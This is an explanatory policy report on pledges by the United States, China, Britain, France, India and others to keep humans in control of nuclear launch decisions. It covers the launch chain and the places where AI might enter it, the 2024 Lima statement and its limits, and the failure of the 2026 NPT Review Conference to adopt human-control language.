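# Human control over nuclear launch decisions as an area of agreement between rival states

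## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI could enter it

Several nuclear-armed states have made human-control pledges, which declare that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide whether they use nuclear weapons. The United States included one in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, and Britain and France adopted versions later that year, as two former American officials recount in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in the Lima statement of 16 November 2024. These four countries and Russia, which has made no such pledge, are the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. They are rivals and agree on little else about nuclear weapons. How much the principle rules out depends on how a launch would happen.

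Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state learns of an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and passes on the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 systems in American NC3, on the ground, in the air and in space. Keeping AI out of all these systems is very different from keeping the launch decision human. Chris McGuire, one of the two officials in the ChinaTalk interview, calls "no AI in NC3" a garbled version of the principle and "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to help greatly with early warning and wants to reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

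The pledges also differ in scope. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States made a broader pledge to keep a human in the loop, meaning a system cannot complete an action until a person approves it, for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. Most of what NC3 does is inform and execute such decisions.

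### Who can order a launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. He can ask for advice but needs nobody's consent, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must obey an order only if it is legal, but the research service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

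Russia's president is in a similar position. Blair (2007), a former American missile launch officer who became a critic of the system, wrote that the presidents of both countries would face enormous pressure to decide quickly if the other side seemed to have fired.

China's launch procedure is less clear. According to the Washington Times (2024), a US Air Force research institute concluded that Xi holds ultimate launch authority and that China's regional military commands are "probably" outside the chain. The same article attributes sole authority to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi chairs. The public record does not show whether Xi could order a strike alone or would need the commission's agreement. The preference for tight central control is better documented. Cunningham (2020) traces it to 1967 regulations that put the missile force directly under the commission,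 and finds that Chinese leaders have since put strict control ahead of their missiles' survivability when the two conflicted. They also planned to absorb a nuclear attack before sending orders to the launch units, which would spare them the time pressure from incoming missiles that shapes American procedure.

### From warning to launch

The American chain is the best documented of the three. Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a large rocket almost at once, and the data go to three headquarters: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command; Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows the process from there to the missile crews. At the detection stage, AI could distinguish real launches from other sources of heat faster than people can. The Lima statement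 would not cover this use, since nobody is deciding anything yet. The 2022 wording probably would, because few actions are more critical to informing a president than telling him that missiles are on their way.

Officers then have to assess whether the signal is an attack. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes automated displays, voice calls to the sensor sites to confirm them, and the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the warning is valid. The assessment draws on two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. These checks were needed in 1979, when the warning system displayed a Soviet attack because it was running a test scenario, and in 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden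 and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, reports that officers correctly identified every past false warning before it rose to a presidential decision.

AI could combine the sensor feeds with intelligence reports and estimate the probability of an attack. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that there is little data to train or test such a model, so one that does well in simulation may still fail in real operations. The 2022 wording would keep a person at this step, but a government could give the whole assessment to a machine and still claim to honour the Lima statement.

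If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference, and the head of Strategic Command briefs him on his options. Most of these come from the "black book", a set of prepared strikes, but planners can also write new ones during a crisis. Knight-Boyle reports that they can do this fairly quickly for a strike with a few weapons, but that a crisis would not leave time to plan a strike with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives, partly because lawyers must review each plan. AI could speed up this planning, predict casualties and rank the options. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, has said that the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in the loop. The Lima statement does not rule out any of these uses, provided that the president makes the decision. The 2022 wording would require a person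 to approve the material used to brief the president, but would allow AI to write it.

The launch decision is the only step that every human-control pledge covers. A system that selected a strike and ordered it without human involvement would violate all of these pledges.

Next, the president proves his identity with a code on a card known as the biscuit. The command center turns his choice into an encrypted message, reportedly of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Software could do nearly all of this without deciding anything. The danger is that a false order could pass as a real one. Congress addressed this kind of danger in its defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Congressional Research Service quotes a policy statement in the act that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication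 from command authorities".

The final step falls to the launch crews. Five crews of two officers each look after a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and they "vote" to launch by turning keys. Two votes are enough, so six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. Nobody can recall or disarm them afterwards. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes Strategic Command's measure of reliability for this step, the probability that crews will receive a valid order and "perform all necessary actions" to carry it out. Replacing the crews with a machine that never hesitates would improve reliability on that measure, but it would also remove the last people able to refuse. The Lima statement does not clearly forbid this replacement, since a human has already made the decision by then. The 2022 wording does cover execution, as does Congress's policy statement,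 which refers to "positive human actions in execution" of the president's order.

### Half an hour on the clock

A missile launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Launch on warning means firing back after sensors detect the incoming missiles and before they land. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs how those minutes would be spent, though its schedule is an outside expert's estimate, not an official one.

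| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call his advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs him on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates; by minute 15 radars have confirmed the attack |
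| 17 to 17.5 | He states his choice and proves his identity |
| 18 to 20 | The command center sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate it and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

That leaves the president seven minutes. Ten minutes pass before he starts to deliberate, and another ten pass between his decision and the launch of the last land-based missile. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who also give him less than ten minutes, and Knight-Boyle quotes Ronald Reagan's complaint that he would have six. Lewis, in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, subtracts only the time needed to fire, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes for warning, conferencing and decision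 combined.

The radars cannot detect a missile in mid-flight until about ten minutes after launch, so a president who decided immediately would be acting on satellite data alone, without radar confirmation.

Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time. On Blair's schedule, the president would then have to choose at about minute five, while officers were still trying to reach his advisers. Planners therefore worry about a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time. One remedy is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. However, Arceneaux argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023) that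 letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis risks unintended escalation. Another remedy is a machine such as Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to ensure retaliation if its leadership was destroyed.

Chambers and colleagues maintain that a launch is possible but never the default. The president can wait, because enough American forces, above all the submarines at sea, would survive a first strike to answer it. They consider a massive launch when there is no attack extremely unlikely, and they value the ability to fire quickly because it makes an attacker less sure of success. Blair described the same arrangements as a "quasi-automatic" process and as "going to war by checklist". The two accounts are compatible, because the president is free to do nothing even though the procedure gives him a menu of strikes and a deadline. A human-control pledge requires a person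 to make the decision in those seven minutes but does not lengthen them. AI might give the president more time if it shortened the assessment or the conferencing.

### AI that decides, recommends or filters

What happens in the same seven minutes depends on AI's role. In the first case, AI makes the launch decision itself. It judges the attack to be real, selects a strike and sends the order. A government that allowed this would break any pledge it had made to keep humans in control of launch decisions.

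Suppose instead that the AI system recommends a response. The president hears that an attack is 95 per cent certain and that one option from the black book would limit the damage best. He can reject the recommendation, but he has little time to find out how the system reached the 95 per cent figure. RSIS warns that a model's advice can look more objective than a human's, which tempts people under pressure to rely on it too much. The Lima statement permits this arrangement, as does the 2022 wording if a person signs off on the advice.

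AI that filters warning data acts earlier and is harder to notice. At minute four in Blair's schedule, the warning teams grade their confidence in the threat. A grade of medium or high brings in the president, but he is not called if they have no confidence. A model that has already discarded some signals as noise and promoted others therefore helps determine whether there will be a decision at all, and the president cannot question data that never reached him. A false alarm might start the decision process needlessly, and a real attack dismissed as a glitch might leave him no time to respond.

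Read literally, the Lima statement does not cover filtering. The 2022 American wording does, because it includes "informing". However, software already processes sensor data before any officer sees a warning, and the American wording does not specify which of those processing steps count as critical.

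## What Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, on the margins of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Lima statement is a sentence that each government included in its own readout, the summary a government publishes after a meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". That sentence does not mention AI, but the next one says both men stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". An earlier sentence covers the risks of AI systems, AI safety and international cooperation.

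The state news agency Xinhua published the Chinese readout, written by its reporters Han and Yang. The nuclear line is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance and follows the word 应 ("should"): 维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The natural translation is that the two sides should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The grammar also allows "uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", but the official English version, in *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Commerce, follows the American wording.

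Two more Chinese texts came out the next day. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) is a two-sentence news item on the central government's website. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) is a longer account by a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Text | Human control of nuclear use | AI risks and safety | Military AI |
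|---|---|---|---|
| White House, readout | "affirmed the need" | Included | Included |
| Han and Yang, Chinese readout | "should" (应) | Absent | Absent |
| China's Ministry of Commerce, official English | "stressed the need" | Absent | Absent |
| Xinhua, short item | Adds "instead of AI" | Absent | Absent |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, overview | "affirmed the need" | Included | Included |

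The Chinese Foreign Ministry's overview included all of the agreed language, but China's main readout left out the passages on AI risk and military AI. Anyone who read only the readout might conclude that Beijing had accepted the nuclear principle and refused the language on military AI. Neither government has explained the omission.

### From Woodside to Lima

The idea began on the American side. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed that the United States say so. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the suggestion weird because they couldn't see why anyone would hand such a decision to AI.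 He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because officials there had bigger things to worry about. Getting a Chinese commitment was part of the purpose from early on, and McGuire valued it partly because Beijing is so rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, says Washington worked on this for a couple of years.

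At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed only that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, one reason they did not also agree on human control of nuclear launch decisions was that the two countries had held few direct conversations about military AI, which made even a nonbinding statement an ambitious goal. The Edge Malaysia reported that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the declarations of human control that the United States, Britain and France had already made.

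The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. Both sides brought officials responsible for technology, trade or foreign affairs, and neither listed its defence ministry among the participants. Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons. The American summary, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), describes a candid exchange on AI safety and a complaint about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese summary, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), China protested against American restrictions on Chinese technology and called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, pointed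 out that a leading UN role could sideline the United States.

Four people who attended gave a bleaker account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Chhabra disclosed at a conference that June that China did not accept the American position on nuclear launch decisions. The Washington Times (2024) reported this as a rejection, made in Geneva, of limits on AI in China's nuclear forces. That description is the newspaper's paraphrase, and Chhabra's quoted words only set out American policy and urge every country to sign up to it. China's refusal to endorse the American position does not show that it wants to automate its missiles.

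Prospects for an agreement remained poor through the summer. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) called a formal pact on keeping humans in the loop "highly implausible". Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) reported that in September, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China declined to join a declaration that included human control of nuclear weapons. The declaration was not even binding, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024).

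Two months later, Xi joined Biden in affirming the principle of human control over nuclear launch decisions. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The United States had made a broader pledge of its own in 2022, so China was the country saying something new, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported. When a journalist asked whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now.

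In a later essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and agreeing would put some distance between China and Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. These reasons explain the delay better than they explain why China eventually agreed. Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, said in June 2024 that China avoided any discussion that might imply limits on its growing arsenal, but that it might talk about AI. This may partly explain why China agreed, since a statement on human control doesn't limit the number of warheads.

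### Reading the sentence closely

The word "maintain" implies that humans already control the decision, so neither president had to promise any change. This wording fits both countries' chains of command, even though they differ. It also makes the statement depend on existing practices that the two governments have not fully shown each other.

The Arms Control Association distinguishes a human in the loop from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but need not approve it. A government could describe either arrangement as "human control". Journalists chose the stricter reading. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) and Dawn both reported that humans, not AI, would make the decisions. Sullivan later told Amanpour and Company that the two countries had agreed, as a matter of policy, never to hand the decision to an AI. Biden and Xi probably meant this, but they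 affirmed only a "need" to maintain control, which is a weaker commitment.

The Lima statement also doesn't specify which human must make the decision, so it is compatible with pre-delegating launch authority to an officer. It is unclear whether the statement also allows a leader to write down the conditions for a retaliatory strike and connect a machine that fires once its sensors report that those conditions have been met. The leader could argue that he made the decision when he wrote the conditions. A critic could answer that the machine made it, because no person judged whether the attack was real.

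The narrowest part of the Lima statement is the phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons," which does not cover warning or advice. Whether it covers targeting is less clear. A president who picks a prepared strike chooses its targets at the same time. If he ordered a limited response and let software select the targets, he would still have decided to use nuclear weapons, but the choice of targets might matter more to the people living near them. Unlike the American pledge of 2022, the statement does not mention decisions to stop using nuclear weapons once their use has begun.

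The nuclear sentence does not cover conventional weapons, even when they threaten nuclear forces. An autonomous system with conventional explosives could destroy a warning radar or a missile launcher and push the other side towards a nuclear decision without violating the principle. The companion sentence on military AI applies to such a system, but it requires only prudence.

The sentence does not mention AI, so it would cover a crude automatic trigger as well as an advanced model. Xinhua's added phrase "instead of AI" loses this breadth. Some press accounts overstate the agreement's scope. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes a deal to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which confuses the launch decision with NC3 as a whole, a mistake McGuire complains about.

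### No treaty and no machinery

The statement has no legal force. Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would present it as an agreement, but the verb in the readout is "affirmed". His former colleague Vaddi says, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". Vaddi considers getting the same sentence into both readouts a win by the standards of arms control with China, and he takes it as evidence that the two countries share an intention.

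Biden and Xi did not define their terms or arrange for either side to check the other's conduct. They called in general terms for existing diplomatic and military channels to continue, but did not announce a body to work on the nuclear principle. The Washington Times reported that the United States had also wanted a "risk hierarchy" for military AI and an exchange of information on how each side tests its systems, but neither is in the Lima readouts.

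Vaddi says the difficult work starts with learning how each military is integrating AI, which both keep secret. Nearly a year after Lima, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) still found both governments opaque about AI's role in NC3 in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The Arms Control Association's factsheet, last reviewed in July 2026, records no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice.

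### A first step or a costless one

Sullivan is the main defender of the statement as a first step. He told reporters that "you need to start somewhere", and later called it "a breaking of the seal" between two governments that had agreed on almost nothing about AI or nuclear risk. His best evidence is that the statement was hard to get. China had stayed out of the Seoul declaration only two months earlier, and by joining the United States it accepted a principle that Russia had resisted. Nover called the statement a big victory for Biden. In 2026 some people in the AI industry were recommending the statement to the Trump administration as a model for narrow deals with Beijing, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough*.

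There is a case that neither country gave anything up by agreeing. Lawfare observed after Woodside that Washington had already pledged human control on its own, so a joint pledge would require no concession from it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, called strict human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear", though he wanted China to clear it. If the bar is that low, the agreement is weak evidence of how either side would behave when restraint meant giving up an advantage. Sullivan concedes much of this. He said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and he admits in his essay that it would be hard to find a reasonable person in favour of doing so. Cunningham documented China's long preference for tight central control, which also suggests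 that the agreement required little of Beijing.

The sentence was hard to negotiate, but there is no public evidence that it changed how either country would launch a missile. Its value as a first step depends on later steps, and the next one was slow to come. When asked in Lima whether Trump would carry the understanding forward, Sullivan said he had no assurances. He then urged the incoming team to continue the AI dialogue, and recalls that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

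### What Trump and Xi did with it

No published joint text from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the Lima sentence, but each government has made related statements separately. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control called for humans to bear ultimate responsibility and for weapons systems to remain under human control. The passage that the Arms Control Association quotes covers weapons in general and does not single out nuclear launch. In May 2026 the Trump administration told a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This renewed the 2022 American pledge, which commits only the United States.

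Trump also visited China that month. A list of recommendations in APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* began with a call for the two leaders to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested they could go further and discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis. After the visit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

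When the presidents met again in Washington in September, Xi called for AI development to stay "under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026), but he was speaking about AI as a whole. The closest thing to a joint reaffirmation came in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). Taken literally, that includes the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence for this agreement is Bessent's account, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

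## What the other nuclear powers have pledged

Britain made the oldest pledge in the Arms Control Association's survey of nuclear-armed states. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. The government also urged other nuclear powers to make similar commitments. The words "at all times" cover peacetime as well as the moment of launch, and "political" suggests that control belongs to political leaders rather than military officers.

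The United States and France, which with Britain make up the P3, the Western members of the P5, joined Britain a few weeks later. The three countries submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to that August's Review Conference, which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold about every five years to assess how the treaty is working. The paper lists nine steps on nuclear risk. In the seventh, the P3 promise to maintain "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on nuclear use. The sentence does not mention AI, and the P3 describe the promise as consistent with long-standing policy.

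The P3 wording covers more than the Lima statement because "informing and executing" includes the steps before and after the leader's choice. The P3 also made a commitment ("we will maintain"), while Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control.

The P3 sentence does not explicitly require a human to make the decision itself. It implies that "sovereign decisions" are human ones, and everyone seems to read it that way. The word "critical" is a bigger weakness, because the P3 did not list the critical actions. Three years later, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found broad agreement on keeping human control but no clear definition of the actions that must stay under human oversight.

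In the fifth step on the list, the P3 say they have procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". That is hard to accept for an attack by long-range missiles, because under Blair's schedule an American president would have seven minutes to deliberate.

The working paper also condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions", so Russia was unlikely to sign it. The 2022 conference ended without an agreed document after Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in occupied Ukraine, so the commitment to human control remained a promise by three governments.

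### American policy and law

The United States published its Nuclear Posture Review in October 2022, after the British strategy and the P3 paper. The officials who spoke to ChinaTalk remember the review as the origin of the British and French pledges, which may be true of the discussions inside the governments.

The review replaced "human control and involvement" with the stricter phrase "human in the loop". The Pentagon had used that idea since 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. The review also covered presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so a machine could not decide on its own to stop a nuclear campaign either. This matters if the two sides are negotiating a ceasefire while some of their forces are still firing.

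Congress put part of the principle into law with section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, a policy statement calling for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A president can replace a posture review alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Still, the wording is weak for a law, because it provides only that AI "should not compromise" this requirement. The human-action clause is also narrower than the posture review, because it covers carrying out the president's decision but not informing it.

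The Trump administration renewed the American pledge in its national report to the 2026 Review Conference. The report returned to the wider scope but left out the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to", which had required a person at each critical action. The new wording could mean the same thing, or it could mean that one person somewhere in the process is enough. The administration may have just wanted a shorter sentence.

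American nuclear forces are using more AI. The current head of Strategic Command said in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted these remarks in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Analysing data is part of informing a decision, so the American pledge already applies to systems in use. Their use is compatible with the pledge if people check what the software produces.

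### The declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the United States included the P3 sentence in the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary list of good practices that it proposed for all states. The version it reissued with other countries that November omitted the sentence. Britain and France endorsed the new version, but China and Russia did not. The omission did not cancel the P3's own pledge, but countries that endorse the declaration take no position on nuclear weapons by doing so.

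The Blueprint for Action from the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" and repeats the P3 wording about informing and executing decisions. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan as endorsing the Blueprint. The association's entries for Russia and India mention no endorsement, and China declined to join.

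Differences between the two texts may explain why China refused to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul but agreed to the Lima statement two months later. The Blueprint covered warning, advice and execution, and included many other principles on military AI, while the Lima statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the Blueprint's wider scope, its other principles or the forum, but it is unclear from the refusal which.

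According to SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), all these efforts still centre on keeping a human in the loop, even though AI has advanced quickly since the first of them.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have not joined the NPT, so they take no part in its Review Conferences. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". On 19 October Manish Tewari, a member of the Indian parliament, addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. News India Times (2026) quotes him as saying that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that India holds that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans".

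Tewari's quoted words are milder than the newspaper's account, which presents them as a sharp warning that the choice must stay strictly in human hands. They are also narrower than Misri's. Tewari referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Misri's phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include putting warheads on missiles or raising the alert level. Tewari's sentence is close in scope to the Lima statement, but improves on it by specifying that humans must take the decision, not just control it.

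India's promise matters more than it would have a few years ago because India seems to be giving up the practice of storing its warheads away from its missiles. When the two are stored apart, people have to bring them together before anything can be launched, whatever the software does. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) cites SIPRI's estimate that India had no warheads regularly deployed on missiles in January 2025 and twelve a year later.

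Pakistan accepted the broader P3 wording, including "informing and executing", when it endorsed the Seoul Blueprint. In its response to a UN resolution on military AI, it also noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said it supports this principle, and urged "all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" it. In NPT language, the nuclear-weapon states are the P5, which do not include Pakistan. Pakistan clearly supports the principle, but its statement reads more like advice to the P5 than a promise about its own arsenal.

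The Arms Control Association's survey has no entry for Israel or North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states.

### Human control at the 2026 Review Conference

NPT members had a chance to adopt a common text in New York in the spring of 2026. The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft of the final document on 6 May. It called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). This wording is closer to the British pledge than to the Lima statement. Many countries supported the wording, and several asked for another sentence requiring human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Some also thought the draft did too little about AI in NC3.

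Viet's next draft, on 13 May, added a reference to risks from emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", as the association reported in *Into the Final Week*. The following draft kept the demand for human control and called for measures to reduce the risks of AI. On 21 May, a general reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" replaced the human-control language, as Elbahtimy (2026) reported in *One Day To Go*.

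Russia had objected to the AI passage as unnecessary, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). The paper lists very different supporters of some version of the language, including the Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland, Mexico and South Korea. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts.

Sethi and Samudra nevertheless hold the nuclear-armed states responsible as a group. They note that these states had resisted a UN resolution on human control the previous autumn, and conclude that the states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. This goes beyond the evidence, since the United States renewed its own pledge at this same conference and Sethi and Samudra name no objector except Russia. But the other four may have been content to let Russia object. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied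 by Disputes*, report that the P5 worked together to remove specific commitments on their arsenals from the drafts. Viet was also shortening the whole document, from 93 operative paragraphs to 45 in the version that dropped human control.

The conference ended on 22 May without a final document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. Viet had already removed the human-control language, so agreement on Iran would not have kept it in. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

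### No joint pledge from the P5

The P5 have never publicly made a human-control pledge together. They came closest in their leaders' joint statement of 3 January 2022, which affirmed that "nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Each of the five also said it intended to strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Those measures would surely cover a launch by a malfunctioning machine, but the statement does not address whether a leader may deliberately authorise a machine to launch under certain conditions. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later, and by July the United States, Britain and France were calling on it to recommit to the joint statement "in words and deeds".

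The five could negotiate a pledge through the P5 process, in which their officials have met informally and infrequently since 2010, though never at the level of heads of state. France took over as chair in the summer of 2026. That April, its foreign minister had listed the subjects the five should discuss: strategic risks, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, the nuclear test ban treaty and strategic stability. He did not list AI separately, though it could come up under strategic risks.

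Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the five met again in New York in the week of 5 October. Diplomats confirmed the meeting anonymously, but no government has said what they discussed, so it is unclear whether human control came up.

France has been optimistic about these talks. In her *Concluding remarks* (2026) at the Review Conference, the French ambassador, Anne Lazar-Sury, said the five had expressed "a clear commitment" to start a substantive dialogue on strategic risks. Chinese and Russian officials sounded much less willing. China's disarmament chief had said in April that his country had no interest in the multilateral talks the United States was proposing. After the conference, the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the conditions for a substantive strategic dialogue were "fundamentally lacking".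 A joint human-control pledge would be easier to negotiate than limits on warheads, but Russia would have to accept a P5 sentence it had just called unnecessary in New York.

### The pledges side by side

Russia has joined none of the other countries' pledges, but it has described its own practice. In its national report to the 2026 Review Conference, Russia describes "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and calls this approach constant despite technological progress. strategicsimplicity (2026), in the nuclear policy newsletter *Messages from Moscow*, believes that Russia had not made such a statement before. The Arms Control Association counts all of the P5 as having affirmed the principle. Russia's statement is weaker than a pledge, however, because it doesn't promise other countries that the practice will continue.

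Perry World House (2026), an international affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says that governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. This conflicts with the association's count less than it seems to, because several governments have made political promises but none has accepted a treaty obligation.

The pledges differ enough in wording that a government could keep one while breaking another. Replacing launch crews with software, for example, would violate the P3 pledge but arguably not the Lima statement.

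| State | Source and date | Words used | What is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Its nuclear weapons at all times |
| United States, Britain, France | P3 working paper, 29 July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Warning, advice and execution; the human decision is implied |
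| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop'" | The same steps, for starting and ending nuclear use |
| United States, Britain, France, Pakistan | REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" | The same steps as the P3 paper |
| United States, China | Lima statement, 16 November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
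| United States (Congress) | Defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" | Carrying out the president's decision; validating orders |
| Pakistan | Response to UN resolution 79/239 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
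| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions about nuclear weapons, including use |
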